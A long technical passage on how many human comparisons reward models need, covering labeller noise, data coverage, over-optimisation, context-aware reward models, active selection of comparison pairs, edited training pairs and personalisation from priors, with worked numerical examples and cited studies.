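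A simple way to allow for different labellers is to multiply the difference between two responses' scores by a number $\beta$ for each person. If the scores differ by 1, someone with $\beta = 3$ picks the higher-scoring response 95 percent of the time, and someone with $\beta = 0$ picks at random. This describes careful and careless labellers, but not two careful people with different tastes. Liu and colleagues therefore also discuss models in which the weights on the features depend on the person. They point out that developers first have to decide whether they want an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

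The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how many comparisons it needs. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the $16d$ rule would require 128 billion comparisons, yet one trained on 290,000 beat the best earlier open model. One reason is that most of the network has little left to learn after its original training. Another is that many features hardly vary between responses, and training that discourages large weights makes little use of them.

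Statisticians capture the second effect with an *effective dimension*. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th independent combination of features and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, it is

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda}.$$

For example, suppose 100 combinations have a variance of 1, 3,996 have a variance of 0.001, and the penalty is 0.1. The effective dimension is then about 130, although there are 4,096 weights. But the penalty also makes the model largely miss any preference that depends on the low-variance combinations.

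### Comparisons have to cover what the trained model will write

A language model can behave badly after training even if the reward model has a low average error on the dataset. Suppose people have compared responses A and B 10,000 times, but A and C only once. A is the best of the three, and its utility is 1 higher than C's. There is a 27 percent chance that the one person who saw C preferred it. If so, the score for C that best fits the data is as high as the reward model allows, and a language model trained to maximise the score will write C. Another million comparisons between A and B would not reduce this risk.

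Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this problem can persist no matter how much data there is. The usual $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate for $n$ comparisons holds only for the kinds of differences that appear in the dataset. They construct cases where always choosing the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every $n$ above 1.

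They also analyse a more cautious rule called *pessimism*, which lowers the score of responses that the data provide little information about. In the example, the standard error of C's score is at least 2, while that of the difference between A and B is a few hundredths, so a large enough deduction rules out C. With this rule, the loss shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that the comparisons cover the good responses well enough.

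According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the highest-score rule is safe only with data on every response that some plausible reward model might rank first, while pessimism needs good data only on the responses of the policy it has to match. But pessimism is harder to use because the learner must know in advance roughly how well its class of models can fit people's preferences.

The KL penalty can also help. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, with this penalty in the objective, a learner can rely on its estimated preferences without a deduction for uncertainty. The learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons to come within ε of the best achievable result, though this guarantee still depends on coverage.

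Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define coverage by comparing variances in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. For each combination of features, they divide its variance among the ideal model's responses by its variance among the responses in the dataset. Their coefficient $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose the starting model writes a short answer 1 percent of the time, while the ideal model would do so half the time. The variances are 0.0099 and 0.25, so $C$ is at least 25. $C$ is this large because only about 2 percent of pairs from the starting model contain one short and one long answer, and the other 98 percent give no information about which length people prefer.

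Kim and colleagues show that a learner may need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ if all the responses come from the starting model. A learner that collects new comparisons as it improves needs only about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For $C = 25$ and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 250,000 comparisons in the first case and 115 in the second.

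The faster method works in rounds. The current language model writes two responses to each prompt, an annotator picks one, and the developers update the model with *direct preference optimisation*, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. After the first round, the model in the example writes more short answers, so more of the next comparisons show whether people like short answers. Each round needs enough comparisons for the update to go in the right direction.

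The proof assumes known features and answers that follow the logistic choice model, so the figure of 115 does not apply to real datasets. The method also needs an annotator available throughout training. Kim and colleagues note that repeatedly training a model on one AI annotator's answers can make it worse.

Poor coverage also appears in experiments with language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports attempts to steer a model towards particular cultural values. Every training method failed when the candidate responses came from ordinary sampling, and all improved when the candidates were more varied.

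### How hard can training push on a reward model?

Even with good coverage, choosing the response with the highest score favours those that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1 and the scores have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will score about 4.6 above the average, but its true quality will be about 2.3 above.

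In this example, true quality keeps rising with the number of responses, but more slowly than the score. True quality can also fall if errors are larger for unusual responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found such a fall in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of people. As the language model moved away from its starting point, true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or declined. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

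Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons allows training to go. In their simplified model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in quality is at most

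$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the learner has no data on any others. Even a perfect learner can only pick the best response it has data on, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the limit from the data by 37 percent, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

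They tested this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, which they used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each trained model, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

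The pattern also held when random choices under the logistic model reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested whether it holds for human preferences.

The formula also suggests that the limit on the KL divergence should grow with $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3. In best-of-N, that corresponds to choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

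### Do reward models follow a stated context?

To test whether a reward model follows context, researchers keep the prompt and both responses the same, change the description of what the user wants, and check whether the preferred response changes. Susan's robot searched for parents in much the same way.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces more than 20,000 such test cases, built with GPT-4 Turbo. In one, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better for a nutrition class and the second for a business competition. Every pair of responses comes with two contexts that reverse which one is better, so a model that ignores the context is right half the time.

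| | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Reward model with 7 billion parameters | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on context | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 cases) | – | 97% | 95% |

Some of the about 34,000 training examples came from the same set of artificial cases, so the improvement may be smaller on real requests. In a harder test, Pitis and colleagues told models that the user wanted bad responses, so worse ones should score higher. One reward model with 13 billion parameters still chose the response that people normally prefer in 72 percent of pairs, compared with 77 percent without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo chose that response in 39 percent of pairs with the instruction.

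Those models are now old, but later ones have had trouble when the relevant information is part of a longer description. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models profiles of simulated users, with about 200 statements of their values and four style preferences. The best models chose the right response in under 75 percent of cases, but their accuracy was above 99 percent when they received only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only cases that GPT-4.1 got right with the relevant statements alone. The drop of about 25 points still shows that extra information makes the task much harder. When values and style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow style.

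A reward model may also have to infer the context from a user's earlier choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that take these choices as input. They then swapped the labels on the choices, so that every response the user had preferred appeared as rejected. 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, even though the examples now described someone with the opposite taste.

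The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97 percent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models rely on other clues, such as the topics a user has asked about, rather than which response the user chose. Their alternative uses each past comparison to adjust a small set of weights directly, in opposite directions for the preferred and the rejected response. It was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods.

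Other training methods have produced models that do follow reversed examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to adapt its judgments to example comparisons. In tests of safety and helpfulness with all the labels reversed, it followed the new standard more closely with more examples. Ordinary reward models, which are fixed after training, could not adapt. Each test reversed one broad standard, which may be easier to learn than an individual user's mixed tastes.

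## Does choosing the comparisons save labels in language-model training?

In theory, a learner that chooses its comparisons can need far fewer answers than one given random comparisons. Developers of language models have less freedom than the theory assumes, because they must choose among responses that a model has written. But 16 responses to a prompt still give 120 pairs, and a program can pick the one that a person will label.

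### How a program scores a pair

To find useful pairs, a program needs some measure of what the reward model doesn't know yet. *Ensemble disagreement* provides one by training several reward models on the same answers from different random starting points. Where the answers settle a question, the models agree, and elsewhere their scores differ. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to one shared language model, which adds less than 5 percent to its size. For each prompt, their program does the following:

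1. The language model writes 16 responses.
2. For each of the 120 pairs, every network in the ensemble gives a probability that a person would choose the first response.
3. The program computes how much these 100 probabilities vary.
4. It sends the pair with the largest variance to the labeller.

One prompt asked whether a passage about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral", and only the choice between these two gives any information about what people want.

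*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also uses an ensemble to choose prompts. Each reward model votes for the best of 20 responses. The prompt goes to the labeller if the votes are spread over several responses, but if most of the votes agree, the ensemble supplies the label.

*Optimal experimental design* uses $I$, the Fisher information that the answers so far give about the weights of a linear utility. Liu and colleagues describe the common D-optimal version, which picks the pairs that make $\ln\det I$ as large as possible and so shrinks the region of plausible weights. A pair with feature differences $z$ and choice probability $p$ raises this quantity by

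$$\ln\bigl(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top I^{-1} z\bigr),$$

where $z^\top I^{-1}z$ is the variance of the estimated difference in utility. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) makes the link between reward models and this older statistical theory, and compares eight scoring rules on language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

*Thompson sampling* is meant to choose good responses as well as informative ones. The program draws two plausible reward models at random and compares the responses they rank first. Suppose 60 of 100 reward models rank response A first, 30 rank B first and 10 rank C first. If the program redraws both models whenever their top responses are the same, it compares A with B 67 percent of the time, A with C 22 percent and B with C 11 percent. The labeller never sees a response that no reward model ranks first.

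Researchers have tried several variants. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, draw the first response this way and choose the second for strength, uncertainty, or a mixture of both. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draw a set of weights, train a policy that is nearly optimal for them, and compare its behaviour with that of the previous policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also test a reversed version, which pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another.

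*Information gain* is the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, give the standard formula in a study of robots that learn what their users value. For $K$ equally plausible reward models with choice probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, it is

$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

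where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, as in the information limit for noisy search. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second removes the part that would remain even if the learner knew which reward model was right.

### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and the program can ask about one of three pairs of letters.

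| Pair | Score of A minus score of B, model 1 | Model 2 | Average chance that A wins | Entropy of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is A with one comma moved | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| A is formal, B is warm | 2.2 | −2.2 | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| A is complete, B stops halfway | 3 | 8 | 98% | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |

A program that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish the comma pair from the pair of formal and warm letters. People will split evenly over the comma whichever model is right, so their answers don't help identify the right model. But one answer about the formal and warm letters makes one model nine times as likely as the other.

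A program that looks for the largest disagreement between the models' scores makes a different mistake. It picks the pair with the unfinished letter, because 3 and 8 are further apart than 2.2 and −2.2, even though both models give the complete letter a very high probability of winning. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by measuring disagreement between choice probabilities, which is largest for the formal and warm pair.

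When the plausible reward models differ only a little, the information gain is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p) \times (\text{variance of the difference in utility}),$$

in units of 1.44 bits. This is half of what the pair adds to $\ln\det I$, so D-optimal design and information gain then rank pairs in the same order.

Annotators also vary in how carefully they answer, which this formula ignores. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that, when real crowd workers classified texts, selection rules that accounted for annotators' mistakes did better than rules based only on how informative each text was. Liu and colleagues describe methods for preference data that choose the pair and the annotator together. If one annotator's $\beta$, the multiplier on score differences, is three times another's, the first annotator's answer about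 a near-tie gives nine times as much information about the utilities.

### Asking only about pairs still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model often needs to get only the direction of a preference right. If a difference in utility is known to lie between 2 and 6, the range is wide but the direction is settled. If it lies between −0.3 and 0.5, the range is narrow but either response could be better. Their simpler algorithm computes

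$$\text{remaining doubt} = \text{half the width of the range} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

for each pair and asks about the pair with the most. The wide range gets −2 and the narrow one 0.3, so the program asks about the narrow one.

Their other algorithm comes with a bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular collection of pairs. Its main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}.$$

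Here $\lambda$ sets the share of labels that each pair gets, $H_\lambda$ is the average information per label under those shares, and $\theta$ contains the true weights. The fraction compares the uncertainty about a pair with its true difference in utility, so a collection is hard if it contains near-ties that are hard to judge from labels on other pairs. Apart from logarithms and fixed constants, this term is within a factor of about 3 of the least possible when no difference in utility exceeds 3. For differences of up to 5, the factor is about 19.

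Suppose there are 20 pairs, each testing a separate weight, and 19 of the weights are 1 while the last is 0.1. A rule that reduces all uncertainty evenly keeps collecting labels on every pair until the last one's direction is clear, which takes on the order of 2,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm drops each pair once its direction is clear and needs on the order of 120.

About 100 of those 120 labels go to a single pair on which people choose the better response only 52.5 percent of the time. A developer who can accept a mistake on that pair could stop much earlier. The algorithm with the general bound also needs people to label all the chosen pairs a second time at the end, because its confidence calculation is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers.

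Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human choices between an assistant's responses. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fixed and learned only the weights on its features, revealing stored human labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their algorithm was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other selection rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while picking the pairs with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun show these results as curves and don't state how many labels their algorithm saved.

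They also used the learned reward models to pick the best of eight new responses. On average, two larger reward models rated the new method's picks above those of all five alternatives, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The test is also limited because each pair has one fixed, stored label. The program therefore can't ask again about a near-tie, which is where most of its questions would go under the theory.

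### How many labels did choosing save?

Other experiments train the language model along with the reward model, so they need labels for new responses as the model produces them. All such experiments in the table got these labels from a program instead of people.

| Experiment | Who writes the responses | Prompts | Labeller | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cercola and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million parameters | Anthropic HH | PairRM, a reward model | Random pairs |
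| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion | 200,000 internal prompts | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Pairs collected before training, and random pairs during training |
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 1 to 8 billion | UltraFeedback | Reward model | Pairs sampled during training, and two other exploration methods |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 open models | Four datasets | Large language model | Random and other fixed pairing rules, and dueling-bandit methods |

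Cercola and colleagues' reward model predicted 59.7 percent of choices correctly after 1,400 labels, compared with 56.1 percent when trained on random pairs. These are averages over three runs with 500 test prompts, and chance alone would typically move a single accuracy score on such a test by about 2 points. With 3,500 labels, the best of five versions of their method reached 63.5 percent and the worst 58.7, compared with 54.9 for random pairs, but this was a single run.

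Asghari and colleagues report a much larger saving. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate of ordinary training with 200,000, which collects all the pairs from the original model before training starts. Their method also collects pairs from the model as it improves, and it adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents a collapse they saw in earlier methods. The tenfold saving therefore comes from several changes.

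The fairest test of choosing the pairs compares Asghari and colleagues' method with a version that makes the same other changes but picks two of the 16 responses at random. Their plots show a clear advantage for choosing the pairs, but they don't report how many labels it saves. They report two- to fivefold savings in earlier work.

They also predict that a million labels would achieve as much as a billion would in ordinary training. This estimate comes from a fitted curve in which the win rate approaches 100 percent as the number of labels grows, but real people may disagree too much for any model to win every comparison. For ordinary training, they extended the curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they had used. The simulated labeller also favours the learner, because it has one fixed utility for each response and makes errors exactly as the logistic choice model assumes.

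Singhal and colleagues' method had a higher win rate than all three alternatives at most label counts, up to 30,000 labels for the Qwen model. Its lead over the closest competitor was small but consistent for the smallest Llama model and larger for Qwen. Part of the saving comes from labels that the ensemble supplies. The language model trains on these labels, but the ensemble doesn't, because it would be learning from its own predictions.

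Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat fixed pairing rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The methods that choose pairs need a judgment on only two responses for each pair, while some of the fixed rules need more. The rule behind the original UltraFeedback dataset needs ratings of four responses per prompt, and pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst needs ratings of all 30.

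*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the language model a bonus for writing kinds of response that past comparisons have covered poorly. Zhang reports that this consistently beat strong baselines. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports similar savings for a different kind of label, where annotators check the individual steps of a solution. Choosing which solutions to check matched the accuracy of full annotation at half the cost, and was 3.3 percent better than random selection at that budget.

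### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from choosing the comparisons. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, collecting new pairs during training. Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the model was least sure what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point on prompts about harmlessness, averaged over three runs.

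| Labeller | Language model | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77% | 73% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% |
| | Gemma-2B | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 79% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| | Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% |

Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that a modern language model needs only light steering and already writes varied, relevant responses, so almost any pair is useful. But they tested only one rule, which picks pairs with large differences in score. These may often be pairs like the complete and unfinished letters, where the answer is nearly certain. Their result is therefore weak evidence against rules that pick pairs on which the members of an ensemble disagree.

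An earlier version of the same approach also had mixed results, doing well with a Gemma model but worse than random selection with Llama-2, according to *ActiveDPO* (2025). Cercola and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 chose pairs by ensemble disagreement and found that this made performance worse on some tasks.

Oh, Lee and colleagues found that choosing the comparisons did help in runs where training was unstable. With a safety-focused reward model as labeller, training on random pairs lowered the Gemma model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with large differences between runs, while training on chosen pairs left them unchanged. Win rates can be misleading when training collapses like this. In one run, the model's win rate rose above 70 percent even though it ended up giving only empty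 responses.

The advantage may also shrink as data accumulate. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), random selection caught up with more sophisticated selection methods as the number of labelled documents grew, and sometimes overtook them. A large random sample already contains most of what a selection rule would pick. Asghari and colleagues predict that, for preference data, the savings will instead grow with the number of labels. The finding and the prediction concern different tasks, and nobody has tested the prediction at the scale where it matters.

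There is little evidence from human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used them to train classifiers for hate speech on TikTok, and choosing which texts to label gave only a small improvement over random selection. In the same study, 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29, less than the $44 for 530 human labels, and produced a better classifier in most cases. However, a language model can apply a definition of hate speech more easily than it can predict what a particular person prefers.

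### The cost of candidates and batches

Choosing pairs takes computing time. In Oh, Lee and colleagues' experiments, one round of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds with chosen pairs and 9 seconds with random ones. *ActiveDPO* argues, however, that good human labels usually cost far more than computing.

Both can be right, depending on how much choosing the comparisons saves. If choosing cuts the number of labels by a factor $f$ and a label costs $c$, it saves money as long as selection costs less than $(f-1)c$ per label. The hate-speech labels cost about 8 cents each, so selection could cost up to about 4 cents per pair if it reduced the labels needed to two-thirds ($f = 1.5$), and about 70 cents if it reduced them to a tenth. Careful comparisons of long responses would cost more than 8 cents, so more computing would be worth paying for. For labels from a cheap AI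 model, very little would be.

People also label in batches, because developers can't retrain a model after every answer, and a batch can test the same thing many times. Suppose ten unrelated weights are equally uncertain, each with a variance of 4, and each answer about a near-tie tests one of them. If the program scores each pair separately and takes the top 50, all 50 may test the same weight. That weight's variance would drop to 0.08, but the other nine would stay at 4. Asking five questions about each weight would reduce all ten variances to 0.67.

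D-optimal design avoids this repetition because it can update the matrix $I$ after each pick without waiting for the answer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this method to fill their batches, but the design can't be adjusted for surprising answers until the next batch. Asghari and colleagues limit repetition more simply, by taking one pair from each of 64 prompts.

### Near-ties or clear differences?

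These methods differ in which pairs they select for labelling. Zhao and Jun's rule favours near-ties. Singhal and colleagues discard near-ties by dropping any pair for which the ensemble's predictions are, on average, at least about as uncertain as a 71 to 29 split. Melikidze and colleagues look for responses that may differ greatly in quality, and report that this gave the best results overall.

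Which pairs to label depends on how the labels will be used. A reward model that must rank every pair correctly needs labels for the close pairs. In direct preference optimisation, each labelled pair also trains the language model to make one response more likely and the other less likely. A pair with a clear difference provides a reliable training signal, even if anyone could have predicted its label.

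Singhal and colleagues' filter keeps the formal and warm letters from the example, where the two reward models make opposite predictions, each with 90 percent confidence. It removes the comma pair, but it also removes pairs where the reward models put the chance at 40 and 65 percent, and those pairs could still provide information about the weights.

Pairing a response from a large model with one from a small model is an easy way to produce a large difference in quality. No one has to label the pair, because the large model's response is presumably better. But the responses differ in much more than quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs from two Qwen3 models with 32 and 0.6 billion parameters. The large model's response was longer in 81 percent of pairs, with a median difference of 524 characters. A learner could get most of these pairs right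 by always preferring the longer response. In some pairs, formatting such as bold text also revealed which model wrote the response.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

For text, the nearest equivalent of a swap is a response and an edited copy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) provides templates for producing such copies. The templates give a language model two responses, their scores and one attribute that might explain the difference in scores. The model then rewrites the lower-scoring response to be better on that attribute, or the higher-scoring one to be worse, and must focus its changes on that attribute. If the reward model's score hardly changes, or moves in the wrong direction, the developer has found a weakness.

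Developers can also train on edited responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses reward models that give higher scores for unwanted features because those features often appear in the responses people preferred. If neither response in a pair has the feature, a language model adds it to the rejected one. Training on the new pair teaches the reward model to score the preferred response above the edited one.

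For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response flatters the user, and people preferred the flattering response in 600 of them. A reward model that looked only at flattery would give it a weight of $\ln(600/400)$, or 0.41. Adding 200 edited pairs in which the flattering response loses makes the count 600 to 600, and the weight drops to zero. These pairs require no human answers, but they reflect the developer's decision that flattery shouldn't count and add no information about what people want.

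They aren't true swaps either, because the winner differs from the edited response in everything that distinguished the original pair. A true swap would compare the rejected response with its own edited copy. A person's choice between the two would depend only on the added feature, if the edit changed nothing else.

Edits often change something else as well. If each edit that makes a letter warmer also adds 50 words, the reward model may score warmth higher because people liked the extra length. The developer can separate the two effects with edits that add 50 words without adding warmth, but only after noticing the change in length. Measuring length and formatting before and after each edit would catch the most obvious cases. A change in tone that makes an answer sound less certain is harder to detect.

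Attempts to remove a preference for length can also overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work that balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data, or separated length from the rest of the score. Both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

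Preference over response length is conditional, and its parent is the request. Suppose people prefer the shorter response for 80 percent of requests and the longer one for the other 20 percent, and the responses differ only in length. A reward model that always prefers the shorter response is right 80 percent of the time, and one that ignores length is right half the time. To be right every time, a model needs a separate row for each kind of request, so the developer needs edited pairs for both kinds, with labels that reflect what people want in each.

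*Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one feature at a time can shift the bias to another. Reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together and are each some evidence of quality. If longer responses no longer score higher, training may push the language model towards headings or a confident tone instead. A swap that tests only length wouldn't reveal this.

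## Can prior knowledge or plain statements replace comparisons?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the learner knows only the general form of Susan's preferences, so it must handle every model in the class, however unusual. A robot that has dressed other people, or that can ask Susan to describe her taste, starts with a good guess about which models are likely.

### Average and worst-case numbers of answers

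Suppose the most Susan would pay extra for a direct flight falls in one of eight $100 bands between $0 and $800. Each band is a possible model of her preferences. If all eight are equally likely and she answers correctly, binary search finds the right band in three answers, and no method needs fewer on average.

Now suppose the robot knows that 90 percent of travellers like her have a limit under $100, and that the other seven bands are equally likely. It should ask about $100 first. Nine times out of ten she says no and the search is over. Otherwise, seven bands remain, which take 20/7 more answers on average. The overall average is

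$$1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{20}{7} \approx 1.29.$$

The worst case gets slightly longer, at four answers instead of three, but it is now rare.

The *entropy* of the robot's prior extends the earlier formula for a yes-or-no answer to any number of possibilities:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The average number of correct yes-or-no answers needed to identify the right model is at least the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the models beforehand. If the learner may ask any yes-or-no question about which model is right, the best strategy needs, on average, less than one answer more than the entropy. The entropy equals the worst-case bound of $\log_2 M$ answers for $M$ models when all the models are equally likely, and is lower otherwise. For the eight bands, it is 3 bits when all are equally likely and 0.75 bits when one has a 90 percent probability and the other seven share the rest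 equally.

Comparisons don't allow every such question. If the likely band is $300 to $400, the entropy is still 0.75 bits, but the robot has to ask about both ends of the band to confirm it, and the average rises to 2.13 answers. Swaps can be even more restrictive. Suppose Susan has 20 unconditional preferences, and she has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the majority on each one, independently of the others. The entropy is 9.4 bits, but each swap tests one preference, so a robot that has to be certain must ask all 20 questions. If it asks nothing and assumes she always agrees with the majority, it gets 18 of the 20 right on average. The prior therefore saves far more questions for a learner that can accept a few mistakes.

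### When the prior is wrong

The robot may have learned its 90 percent from business travellers whose employers refuse to pay for direct flights, while Susan is on holiday.

| What the robot assumes | What is true | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All bands equally likely | Anything | 3 |
| 90% under $100 | 90% under $100 | 1.29 |
| 90% under $100 | All bands equally likely | 3.5 |
| 90% under $100 | 90% between $700 and $800 | 3.94 |

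If every answer is correct, the wrong prior adds at most about one question on average. The robot still finds the right band because it keeps asking until only one band is left.

Errors in the answers make a wrong prior more dangerous. Suppose Susan errs 30 percent of the time, and the robot keeps asking about $100 until it is 95 percent sure whether her limit is higher. It starts out 90 percent sure that her limit is not higher. A single "no" raises this to 95.5 percent, and the robot stops. If her limit is above $100, the robot will reach the wrong conclusion 43 percent of the time. When the prior is right, few people have such a limit, and the robot is wrong for 4 percent of travellers, in line with its target. When all eight bands are in fact equally likely, it is wrong for 37 percent of them, although it is at least 95 percent sure each time.

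A prior that gives the right model a probability of zero is worse, because no number of answers can raise that probability. Any method that considers only certain models gives all other models a probability of zero.

### Learning from other people

The program that advised pregnant women on testing needed only a few questions because it started from other women's utilities. Reward models can use other people's comparisons in a similar way. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base functions:

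$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iJ}\phi_J(x,y).$$

One base function might score how formal a response is and another how concise it is. The weights $w_{i1},\dots,w_{iJ}$ belong to person $i$. PReF first fits the base functions and weights together to comparisons from many people, keeping track of who made each choice. It then holds the base functions fixed, so it has to learn only $J$ weights for a new person.

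Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six base functions with 40 comparisons per person. The earlier rule requires at least $16d$ answers for a typical error of 0.5, so six weights need at least 96 answers, compared with about 66,000 for 4,096 features. Fewer answers can be enough if the model only has to predict which response someone prefers. PReF also penalises large weights, which amounts to a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero.

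For each question, PReF picks the pair of responses whose difference in score is most uncertain given the answers so far. It can also use a language model to write responses that test the most uncertain combination of weights. In one experiment with simulated people, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons so the program could learn their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's normal response and a personalised one. They preferred the personalised response 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent). The base functions came entirely from simulated users with traits such as a preference for long or short answers, so even rough, artificial data on how people differ was useful.

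### How reliable are the gains?

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same kind of weighted sum, but require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They tested it on new people from three datasets:

- PersonalLLM has simulated users, whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. Each new user supplied nine comparisons.
- TL;DR has human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Each new annotator supplied 50 comparisons.
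- PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who judged chatbot responses in their own conversations. Each new participant supplied about four comparisons.

A year later, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe and its own method, VRF, on the same datasets. The table gives the share of new people's choices that each model predicted correctly. The PersonalLLM figures are for the users with the most diverse tastes.

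| Dataset | 2025: one shared model | 2025: LoRe | 2026: one shared model | 2026: LoRe | 2026: VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

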